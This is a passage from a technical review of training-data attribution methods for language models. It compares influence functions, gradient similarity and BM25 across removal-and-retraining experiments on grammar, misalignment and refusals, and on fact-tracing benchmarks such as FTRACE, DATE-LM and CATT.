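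Redundancy doesn't fully explain EK-FAC's poor results, because the method also did poorly in their test where the cause of misalignment was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed half of the mixture. The misalignment rate was 18.7% with all the data, 13.9% after removing a random half and 12.2% after removing the half EK-FAC selected. With 800 answers per model, sampling error alone could explain the difference between the last two rates. The language model that read each example identified 97% of the risky advice, and removing the examples it chose eliminated misalignment.

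The number of risky examples EK-FAC left in the data, 1,751, doesn't by itself explain its failure, even though Paulo and colleagues needed only about 300 to produce misalignment. A method based on activations left more, 1,942, and still reduced misalignment to 6.1%, so EK-FAC evidently missed examples that mattered. The two studies used different data and queries. Paulo and colleagues built their queries from the model's own answers, weighted by how harmful they were, which may have made their scores more accurate.

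How closely the query matches the final measurement probably matters too. In the WikiText-2 experiment, the scores predict changes in the loss on 50 passages, and the experiment measures that same loss. Luo and colleagues computed scores for short refusals written by another language model, then measured how often the fine-tuned models declined, in their own words, to answer different questions. Deleting the top-ranked examples could have changed the probability of the original refusals, as predicted, without changing how often the models declined. Measuring both would show whether the influence estimates failed or the refusals were a poor stand-in for the behavior.

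The share of data removed seems less important. Luo and colleagues removed only 2.5% in their main experiment, but removing 5% did not help, and Rosser and Lee saw little effect on most habits even at 25%. The difference in share might explain why the two groups disagree about refusals, although Rosser and Lee got their best results on refusals with probes and a language-model judge, not with EK-FAC. Nobody has varied the origin of a behavior, the query and the amount removed one at a time.

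### The top of the ranking and the size of the effects

Removing the top $k$ examples doesn't necessarily remove the $k$ examples with the largest combined effect. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) illustrates this with a line fitted to five points. One point changes the slope more than any other when removed alone, so a ranking puts it first, but the three points whose joint removal changes the slope most do not include it. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) finds that rankings by individual influence can fail this way even in simple models, and that recomputing the scores after each removal helps. If removing the top-ranked examples has little effect, the scores may be wrong, or they may be right about single examples but miss a more important group.

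A successful removal shows that the top $k$ examples matter more than random ones, but not that they are in the right order. It also doesn't show whether the rest of the ranking is accurate, unless the experimenters test other parts of it, as Paulo and colleagues did with tenths of the data.

Like the LDS, the test ignores the size of the predicted effects. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) points out that the prediction for a group is a straight-line extrapolation, so its size may well be wrong. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that such predictions tend to be too small when a model has many parameters relative to its training examples, even in logistic regression.

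In the WikiText-2 experiment, removing EK-FAC's top 300 examples raised the loss by about 0.04 per token compared with random removal. The scores of those 300 examples can also be used to predict the size of the rise, but EK-FAC's better result than TracIn didn't depend on whether that prediction was accurate. A developer can use a ranking that passes this test to choose which examples to remove first, but still has to fine-tune again to find out how much the model changes.

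## Pretraining again without part of the corpus

A model trained from scratch cannot have learned the behavior before the experiment begins, because the experimenters control all of its training data. In late 2026, two groups trained small language models from scratch on edited corpora, each asking the converse of the other's question.

To test whether the sentences that influence functions rank highest matter, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removed them, trained again and measured how much performance dropped. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, first trained models without certain data to confirm that it mattered, then checked whether attribution methods ranked it at the top.

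A method can pass either test and fail the other. If it finds sentences that help the model but misses others that help more, removing its choices will make the model worse, yet data known to be important may be missing from the top of its ranking. A method that only matches a keyword may rank ten relevant sentences first and fill the next 60,000 places with useless ones, so removing its choices may do little harm.

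### Direct and indirect evidence for a rule of grammar

Grammar suits these experiments because software can find most sentences that contain a given construction. Both groups test models' grammar with minimal pairs, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. Most of the pairs come from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 contrasts.

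Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, had already used such pairs to study what a model learns about a construction when its corpus contains no examples of it. For the pair about the sketch, they deleted every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, which removed 18.5% of a Wikipedia corpus. They built 15 such filters and trained small Transformers on each filtered corpus with five seeds. Accuracy on the targeted pairs fell by only 4.62 percentage points on average.

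The models must therefore have relied largely on other sentences. For instance, a model could learn about prepositional phrases from the objects of sentences and about agreement from simpler subjects. Sentences that contain the construction are direct evidence for it, and other sentences that help a model learn it are indirect evidence. Patil and colleagues showed that indirect evidence exists but did not identify which sentences provide it.

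### Removing 60,000 influential sentences

Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find those sentences. They trained five reference models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, copying the earlier architecture and corpus. The five models differ only in their initial weights.

The query for each of the 15 phenomena was a set of several hundred minimal pairs. In place of accuracy, they used a smooth loss based on the margin $m$ between the grammatical sentence $x^+$ and the ungrammatical one $x^-$:

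$$m=\log p(x^+)-\log p(x^-),\qquad \text{loss}=\log(1+e^{-m}).$$

The gradient gives each pair a weight of $1/(1+e^{m})$. This weight is 0.5 when the model has no preference and less than 0.01 when the margin $m$ is 5, so the scores mainly reflect pairs that the model gets wrong or barely right. The curvature estimate came from EK-FAC. Each score was also divided by the size of the training sentence's gradient, much as in TrackStar.

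For each phenomenon and reference model, they set aside the direct evidence and removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then trained a new model with the same initial weights and data order, and tested it on pairs they had not used for the scores. For comparison, they trained models without each of three other groups of 60,000 sentences:

- random sentences, matched to the influential ones in length and word frequency
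- the sentences with the highest BM25 scores for the words in the query pairs
- random direct evidence, for the five phenomena with enough of it

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for nine of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without influential indirect evidence | Without BM25's choices | Without random direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
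| Agreement with regular and irregular plurals | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 78.2 | 69.1 |
| Passive verbs | 86.9 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| "At least" and "at most" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 74.3 | 71.3 |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 | 82.4 | – |
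| "Ever" in questions | 31.0 | 33.0 | 3.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | 59.1 | 62.1 | 33.6 | 60.8 | – |
| Reflexive in "It's herself who ..." | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 58.7 | – |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five reference models. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points across the phenomena, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected with BM25 had little effect, except on "ever" in questions. These results are strong evidence that the ranking finds sentences that matter as a group. They don't show that the curvature correction helped, because no model was trained without the sentences that plain gradient similarity would have chosen.

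The drops in accuracy were also specific to the phenomenon targeted. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points relative to the full-corpus models, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by a median of 0.3. The exceptions are unsurprising. For example, agreement between a determiner and its noun ("those horses") and the same agreement with an adjective in between ("those lucky guys") share 38% of their influential sentences, and removing the sentences for one lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

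The largest losses may not reflect lost knowledge of grammar. Accuracy ended below 50% only in the five phenomena with the largest extra losses. There the models preferred the ungrammatical sentence most of the time, whereas a model that hadn't learned the rule would probably guess. On three of the five, the full-corpus models were already near or below chance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, where a model hasn't learned a rule well, removal may only shift its preference for one sentence template over another. The held-out pairs use the same templates as the query pairs, so they can't show whether a model lost the rule or only changed its template preference. The losses of 8 to 12 points on agreement, where the full-corpus models did well, are more convincing evidence about grammar.

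Removing direct evidence did less damage than removing indirect evidence, which is surprising, but the comparison is uneven because the direct evidence was a random sample and the indirect evidence was the top of an influence ranking. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, the sample was only 13% of the direct evidence available. Removing the highest-ranked direct evidence would have been a fairer test. The ranking favors direct evidence. Sentences with the "there are" construction and a quantifier are 1.2% of the corpus but 90 of the 100 most influential sentences for that construction.

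Some of the indirect evidence contains the tested construction itself. One influential sentence for determiner-noun agreement is "It is not positioned to compete with those products", which the filter missed because "products" is not on the benchmark's list of nouns. Other influential sentences contain related constructions. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" resembles the pairs in which a reflexive follows a relative clause, except that its subject contains a prepositional phrase instead. For the 11 phenomena where the comparison is possible, the influential sentences at least partly met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. They shared only slightly more vocabulary with the query pairs than random sentences did.

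For two phenomena, removing the top 20,000 sentences caused about 60% of the extra accuracy loss from removing 60,000. This is consistent with the ranking putting more useful sentences first, though the effect of each further removal could also shrink for other reasons. Dai and colleagues note that none of these results show that the scores predict the size of the accuracy loss.

### Checking whether known evidence ranks high

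Sindlinger and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They split the corpus into sentences with and without a given property, then trained one model on everything and another only on the sentences without it. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences appear to have made the difference for these. Finally, they ranked the training data for those queries and measured precision as the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

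Fact-tracing benchmarks also compare a ranking with labeled documents, but they generally omit the second step and rely on the assumption that the model learned the fact from those documents.

The ranking uses a contrast between two scores. For a training sentence $z$, it is

$$\Delta(z)=\text{score}(z,s^+)-\text{score}(z,s^-),$$

where $s^+$ is the correct sentence and $s^-$ the incorrect one. Suppose the pair is "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence about injured boys should get similar scores for both, which cancel out, and what remains should reflect the choice of pronoun.

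The experiments used GPT-2 models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The largest model has about 356 million parameters. The experiments compared K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity. All three used compressed gradients scaled to length one, so they differ mainly in how they handle curvature.

The four grammatical properties were quantifiers after "there are" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars"), polarity items such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, the word order of questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"), and reflexive pronouns. The table gives results for the largest corpus.

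| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Queries kept | Precision of gradient similarity | Precision of TrackStar | Precision of K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order of questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
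| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC had the highest precision for all four properties. For facts, TrackStar was best and K-FAC was close behind, but precision reached only 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Gradient similarity was the weakest method in most of the results. Sindlinger and colleagues describe it as consistently the weakest, but its precision on the word order of questions was more than twice TrackStar's. In a smaller comparison, the extra correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC raised average precision by only 0.2 points.

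The contrast gives the methods help that they would not usually have in ordinary use, because someone tracing a model's answer usually has no matching wrong answer. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there are" quantifiers, questions and facts, but substantially lower precision for reflexives and polarity items.

The second step is the main strength of the design, but it worked unevenly. Filtering barely affected "there are" quantifiers. The filtered model still got 91.3% of the pairs right, perhaps because the filter missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample. The best precision in the study is therefore based on 69 pairs. The filter for questions was even less accurate. About 38% of the sentences it selected were irrelevant, and it missed about 38% of the relevant ones.

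Some of the retained queries may also reflect chance. With the largest corpus, filtering out reflexives made 354 correct answers wrong but also corrected 103 wrong ones. With 68 million tokens, filtering corrected more answers than it spoiled, raising accuracy by 3.6 points. Yet K-FAC's precision for reflexives was higher with the smaller corpora than with the largest. High precision there can't be good evidence that the method found the cause of the behavior, since removing the supposed cause did no overall harm. For reflexives and questions, precision was also only a little higher on pairs the model had learned than on pairs it hadn't, so the scores may partly measure how much a training sentence resembles the query.

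BM25 recovered reflexives with 100% precision and matched K-FAC on questions. In every other case, it did worse than the best attribution method. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, so the contrast reduces BM25 to a search for that pronoun, and the filter that defined the property also searched for reflexive pronouns. The same contrast makes BM25 worse on facts. If the pair is "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", only the countries differ, so any sentence about France scores well whether or not it mentions Paris. BM25 did substantially better on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone.

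### Why so few facts disappeared

The facts were relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in three differently worded versions of the statement. They considered only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences of the corpus. Filtering lowered accuracy on these facts from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. The full model learned only 52 facts on Common Corpus and 261 on Wikipedia that the filtered model did not.

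One reason is that the models knew few facts to begin with. The full Common Corpus model knew 113 of the 601 it could have learned. The filtered model lost 52 of those, nearly half, but gained 30 others, for a net loss of 22. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about one answer also removes a competitor to other answers. For example, without "Warsaw", the model may correctly choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

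The rest of the explanation is that a model can learn about a fact from sentences that don't state it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this on early checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They resumed pretraining for 150 to 500 steps on edited data and measured accuracy on facts that the original model had learned during those steps. When they replaced the documents that mention both entities in a fact, accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentions either entity, accuracy fell to that baseline. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. However, the second edit replaced 17% to 44% of the documents, while the first replaced less than 5%.

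Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also removed sentences that mention only one of the two entities. They exempted entities with 30,000 or more mentions, because deleting every sentence about France, for instance, would have changed the whole corpus. Many sentences about common entities stayed in the filtered data, as did any that used a name the filter didn't recognize.

Among the top ten sentences that K-FAC chose for facts from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame scaling gradients to length one, which gives a single name in a very short text a large weight. A few sentences stated the same relation for another entity, such as the capital of a different country.

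The precision for facts counts all single mentions as misses, even though the filter had removed many of those sentences as possible evidence. This understates how well the methods did, while the sampling overstates it. To save computation, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked only 5 million of the 146 million Common Corpus sentences, plus all the sentences that support the fact. A ranking of the whole corpus would include about 29 times as many unrelated sentences that could take places in the top ten. They also trained with only one seed, so it is unknown how much the precisions would change in a second run.

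### Combining the two tests

Most of the grammatical sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues counted as misses were related to the property. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "The boy hurt himself", and a sentence with a negation but no polarity item could help with "anymore". They inferred this from reading the sentences, without training a model that lacked them. Dai and colleagues did run that kind of experiment, and the models got worse at the rule. Low precision is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method has failed, at least for grammar, because the sentences it ranks highest may matter without containing the property.

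Whether a sentence counts as a hit also depends on the filter. Both groups tested reflexives with the same set of BLiMP pairs. Dai and colleagues counted a sentence as direct evidence only if the subject of the reflexive contained a relative clause, which is true of about one sentence in 10,000. Sindlinger and colleagues counted every sentence with a reflexive pronoun. The sentence about ESPN's personalities is indirect evidence under Dai and colleagues' definition but would be a hit under Sindlinger and colleagues'.

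This doesn't account for all the misses. The removal experiments measured the combined effect of 60,000 sentences, and many of those could be useless without changing the result. The recovery experiments covered only the top ten sentences for a single pair, where a few bad choices make a large difference. Fragments like the one about Buenos Aires may well be errors, and no experiment has tested whether removing them would affect what the model learns. A developer can reasonably expect a large, highly ranked group to contain sentences that matter, but can't conclude that any particular sentence in it matters, or that a sentence outside the top ten doesn't.

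Finding influential data also doesn't guarantee that deleting it will remove a behavior. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find training data that contributed to toxicity in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Penalizing individually selected tokens, about 2% of the total, during pretraining cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Grammar may have been easier partly because Dai and colleagues scored single sentences, which leave less room for irrelevant material.

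Both studies used models far smaller than those in commercial use. Dai and colleagues used 190 GPU-hours to compute the scores and about 5,700 hours on faster GPUs to train the 275 models.

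## Tracing facts to the documents that state them

Fact tracing tests attribution without retraining. It checks whether a method ranks training documents labeled as stating a fact above other documents. Most benchmarks rely on these labels alone and do not train models on filtered data to confirm that such sentences matter, as Sindlinger and colleagues did.

The labels are a reasonable ground truth if the model could not have learned the fact anywhere else. This is hard to arrange for a fact like Marie Curie's birthplace, which probably appears many times in a model's pretraining data. Most benchmarks therefore fine-tune a model on real facts that it gets wrong or on facts that the researchers made up. If the model answers correctly afterward, the fine-tuning data must have caused the change.

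Suppose four documents state a fact, and a method ranks them 2nd, 3rd, 9th and 40th. Recall at 10 is the share of the four that appear in the top ten, which is 0.75. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten that state the fact, which is 0.3. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank of the best-placed correct document, here 1/2. If the best rank for a second query is 5, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for the two queries is (1/2 + 1/5)/2 = 0.35. MRR ignores every correct document except the best-placed one. Some papers define recall at 10 more loosely and count a query as a full success if at least one correct document reaches the top ten, which would change the 0.75 to 1.

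### FTRACE: real facts and invented ones

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing. They started with Wikipedia abstracts whose sentences were labeled with the facts they state. They blanked out one of a fact's two entities in each sentence, which gave about 1.56 million training examples, and fine-tuned a language model, mT5-base, to fill the gaps. The queries were 31,479 facts written as template sentences, and each fact appears in 83 training examples on average. To find facts the model had learned from these examples, they kept only queries whose answer was not among its top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its first guess afterward.

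Scoring every training example for every query would have taken too much computation, so the methods ranked a smaller pool for each query: the examples that state the fact, BM25's top 100, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. The smaller pool can only help the attribution methods, because it leaves out most of the wrong examples. It doesn't help BM25, because BM25's top 100 are all in the pool.

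BM25 still did best, with an MRR of 0.776, even though Akyürek and colleagues had tuned the other methods extensively but not BM25. The best version of TracIn reached 0.624, similarity of internal activations reached 0.643, and the two combined reached 0.677. The activation method worked best when it used only the embedding layer, which represents words before the model combines them with their context, so much of its success may also have come from shared vocabulary.

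TracIn did worse with gradients from the fine-tuning checkpoints (0.486) than with gradients from pretraining (0.624). Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the cause was saturation. When a model already predicts an answer confidently, its loss and gradient are close to zero, which leaves little signal for a gradient-based method. mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the model may have nearly learned many of the facts before fine-tuning.

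They therefore made a second dataset from 5,000 invented entities with names like "entity-4". Each entity has four names, some with Roman numerals, so a query and the examples that state its answer may have few words in common. On this dataset TracIn had an MRR of 1.00, activation similarity 0.996 and BM25 0.877. BM25's precision at 10 was only 52%, compared with more than 97% for the other two. The results for TracIn and activation similarity are upper bounds because the pool was small. The new dataset differs from the original in both the novelty of its facts and the variety of its wording, so it's unclear which difference made BM25 score lower than the other two methods.

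### TrackStar and the tail-patch test

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied fact tracing to pretraining. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens, and developed TrackStar to search a corpus of that size. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked 19.6 million labeled Wikipedia sentences, an average of 2.5 of which state the fact.

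Their copy of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query, but only 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute most of this failure to how TRAK measures the model's output and to its not scaling gradients to the same length. Evidently, one can't tell much from small-pool results about how a method would do on a whole corpus.

In this kind of task, the gradients of many queries share a large component that comes from the template, such as "is located in the following country". Without a correction, training sentences that merely resemble the template would rank high for every query. Chang and colleagues add a correction to TrackStar that estimates curvature partly from the queries' own gradients, which reduces the weight of these shared components.

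Chang and colleagues also tested whether the retrieved sentences affect the model. In the tail-patch test, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved sentence, using the original training settings, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They repeated this for the top ten sentences for each query and averaged the changes. The table shows the results they presented at a conference in 2025. Recall here has the looser definition. Gecko is a neural text-search model that, like BM25, does not use the model under study. The TracIn and LoGra rows are reduced versions of TrackStar that keep only the corrections those methods use.

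| Method | Tail-patch change (percentage points) | Recall at 10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +0.90 | 0.496 | 0.365 |
| LoGra version | +0.85 | 0.399 | 0.290 |
| BM25 | +0.41 | 0.773 | 0.592 |
| TracIn version | +0.35 | 0.114 | 0.064 |
| Gecko | +0.31 | 0.794 | 0.620 |
| TRAK | −0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

BM25, a text search method, was clearly better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but a training step on TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability 2.2 times as much as a step on BM25's. Chang and colleagues conclude that stating a fact and influencing a model to produce it are different properties. Many of the most influential documents in C4 did not state the fact but strengthened general expectations about a type of relation, a common entity or a name. For example, text about other American colleges might make "USA" a more likely answer when a model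 is asked where Carleton College is. TrackStar found documents that state the fact more often for larger models and for models with more training, so the documents that state a fact and those that influence the answer may overlap more in the much larger models now in use.

The distinction is plausible, but the comparison in the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Each fact has only 2.5 correct sentences on average, so even a perfect search fills most of its top ten with sentences that do not state the fact. The figure for BM25 therefore mostly reflects the effect of those other sentences. The test also favors gradient-based methods, because the change from one small training step is roughly proportional to the dot product of the two gradients, after the optimizer's rescaling. Even so, the TracIn version did slightly worse than BM25.

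The tail-patch test also measures what the finished model can still learn from a text. If a model has already learned a fact thoroughly from one document, another training step on that document will change little, even though a model trained without it might not know the fact. The 19.6 million sentences come from Wikipedia, not from C4, so the model did not necessarily train on them. Chang and colleagues also searched all of C4, but it has no labels, so they used another language model to judge whether each passage states the fact. That model was wrong about roughly one passage in eight.

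### False facts in DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* attributes BM25's success on FTRACE to shared wording, and its own factual task removes much of that overlap. The benchmark takes 20 answers, such as "Italy", and replaces each with a false one, such as "Canada", in half of the relevant training examples. The full training set has 5,473 examples. The queries are held-out questions for which the fine-tuned model gives the planted false answer in all five test runs. A method should rank the altered examples first.

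Tracing an answer to altered training examples is a somewhat different problem from tracing a fact to its source. For example, a model asked where Pietro Ferrero died answers "Canada". One altered training example states that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. It doesn't mention Ferrero, but the model has apparently generalized the replacement of Italy with Canada. Apart from the answer, the query and its supposed source may have almost no words in common.

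BM25 did poorly on the new task, with recall at 50 between 0.24 and 0.31 for the three models tested, while cosine similarity of gradients scored between 0.49 and 0.63. On a version of FTRACE with the same three models, BM25's recall was between 0.78 and 0.87, and no attribution method exceeded 0.26. However, one attribution method, the plain dot product of gradients, scored lower than BM25 on the new task with the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B (0.23 compared with 0.31).

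The paper's retraining check removed the ten top-ranked examples for each entity. Llama 3.1 8B still gave the false answer 27% of the time when the removed examples were those ranked highest by BM25, and 1% of the time when they were ranked by gradient cosine similarity. The dot product again did worse than BM25, at 33%. For the two models with about a billion parameters, the best attribution methods left 12% and 10% false answers, compared with 18% and 22% for BM25. The results table doesn't include a model fine-tuned again on all the data. A new run alone would probably have removed the false answers to some queries, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the size of any one drop.

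On FTRACE, BM25 retrieved far more of the labeled examples than LESS did, but retraining without LESS's top ten choices lowered accuracy more than retraining without BM25's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct answers fell to 29% without LESS's choices and 39% without BM25's.

### Invented functions and rules in CATT

Yu and colleagues argue that nobody can tell why these benchmarks disagree, because their corpora, queries and tasks all differ at once. In October 2026 they released the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which is meant to change one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of invented knowledge.

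In the function task, the researchers added new tokens to the model's vocabulary and taught the model functions that each return a single fixed value. For instance, f2 returns v2 whatever its input. Another language model wrote the training documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. A query such as "The output of f2(67) is" uses a phrase and an input that no training document about f2 contains. The tokens did not exist during pretraining, so the model can only have learned their meaning from these documents.

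The routing task teaches rules for sorting everyday objects. A suitcase with a red strap goes to a queue called Birch, and one without it goes to Cedar. Other properties, such as being torn or heavy, make no difference. The queries use a different noun, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties.

The main experiments cover 50 facts at a time, with between 1 and 50 documents per fact and three random data orders for each version. If $N$ documents state a fact, the measure is recall at $N$, so a perfect method scores 1 and a random ranking about 0.02. The function task can also include distractors, one for every real document. Each distractor is a single line in the exact form of the query, about an irrelevant function that returns the same value.

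TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per function to 0.53 with 5, 0.24 with 10 and 0.07 with 50. EK-FAC's fell less, from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and EK-FAC's to an average of 0.06. On the routing task, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25 scored 1.00 on both tasks without distractors and averaged 0.96 with them, because the query and the right documents both contain the function's name or the properties in the rule.

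Redundancy may not be the only cause of the decline. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model read each document 200 times when each fact had one document but only four times when each had 50. Compression also contributed, since TRAK's recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51 when they projected its gradients to about 127,000 dimensions instead of the usual 4,000. Increasing the number of facts from 50 to 100, with 10 documents each, mattered less for most methods but cut EK-FAC's recall from 0.67 to 0.22.

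### Why confident tokens disappear from the gradient

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to individual tokens. A document's gradient is the average of the gradients at its tokens, and only a few of those tokens carry the fact. In a document about f2, these include the tokens where the value v2 appears.

The usual training loss gives these tokens almost no weight once the model has learned them. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, and the negative log-odds are

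$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p,\qquad L_{\text{LO}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are

$$\frac{dL_{\text{CE}}}{dp}=-\frac{1}{p},\qquad \frac{dL_{\text{LO}}}{dp}=-\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{1-p}=-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The left derivative is $1-p$ times the right one. By the chain rule, the gradient of either loss with respect to the parameters is its derivative with respect to $p$ multiplied by $\nabla p$, so

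$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{LO}}.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length. As $p$ approaches 1, the factor $1-p$ makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish, while the log-odds gradient does not vanish in the same way. Raising the model's raw score for the correct token by a small amount lowers $L_{\text{LO}}$ by exactly that amount, however confident the model is.

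Suppose a document contains an answer that the model predicts with probability 0.99 and the name of an arbitrary item that it predicts with probability 0.2. Cross-entropy multiplies the answer's log-odds gradient by 0.01 and the item's by 0.8, so the irrelevant name gets 80 times the weight of the answer. This makes sense for training, because the model has little left to learn about the answer, but attribution methods need to find the answer token, and this weighting makes it contribute very little. The weighting also explains more exactly the saturation that Akyürek and colleagues suspected.

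TRAK already uses log-odds, but it then multiplies each document's score by one minus the model's average confidence on that document, which brings the scores back toward cross-entropy. As a result, the distractors always ranked highest. The model had memorized the real documents, so their factor was below 0.01, while the distractors' factor was about 0.2.

### Changing the loss and keeping the top tokens

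Yu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with log-odds at every token of the training documents, without changing the estimate of curvature. They also scored each document by averaging the scores of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. The table shows recall averaged over the different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task | Method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
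|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Dot product of gradients | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Dot product of gradients | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules | Dot product of gradients | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

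The two changes together raised recall for six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over all tasks and dataset sizes. TrackStar gained the least and the dot product of gradients the most. In one routing document, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to item names and ranked the document 1,499th of 1,500. Log-odds moved the highest scores to the words that name the queue, and the document rose to 12th.

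Averaging only the top-scoring tokens helps with the distractors partly because it removes the effect of length. Suppose 5 of a document's 250 tokens score 1 and the others score 0. The document's average is 0.02. A distractor of 12 tokens, with one token scoring 0.5 and the others 0, averages 0.04 and ranks higher. If only the top ten tokens are averaged, the real document scores 0.5 and the distractor 0.05. Yu and colleagues found that summing the log-odds scores, without dividing by length, raised EK-FAC's recall with distractors from 0.18 to 0.99. This suggests that the original failure occurred largely because the distractors were so short, not only because they resembled the query.

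TrackStar was the exception: its recall with distractors stayed at 0.13, perhaps because scaling every gradient to length one favors short texts, as Sindlinger and colleagues also suspected. CATT's version of TrackStar also lacked the optimizer correction and the curvature estimate from queries that Chang and colleagues had used, so the full method may perform better.

Changing the loss may help less in pretraining. Chang and colleagues also compared several output measures for TrackStar and found that gradients of the ordinary loss worked best. The factor $1-p$ does the most harm when a model's confidence is high. Their model was trained on its corpus for only two passes, whereas the CATT models made between 4 and 200 passes through a small set of documents and were very confident about them.

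### When shared words are enough

BM25 does better when queries share more distinctive words with the right documents. It does well on FTRACE, where queries contain the same names as the sentences that answer them. It falls behind when the names vary, as with the invented entities, or when the query and document share little besides the answer, as in *DATE-LM*. In CATT, the documents avoid the phrasing of the queries, but both contain the name f2, which is enough for BM25 to find the right documents.

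The attribution methods vary for other reasons. The same gradients that rank documents badly under cross-entropy can rank them perfectly under log-odds. A benchmark may therefore put BM25 first because shared words make its task easy, because the attribution method loses the relevant signal, or both. CATT gives good evidence about the loss of signal but less about the effect of shared words, since BM25 scored at least 0.89 in every version and Yu and colleagues never removed the shared names. The direct evidence about shared words is that BM25's recall fell between FTRACE and the false-fact task, with the same models.

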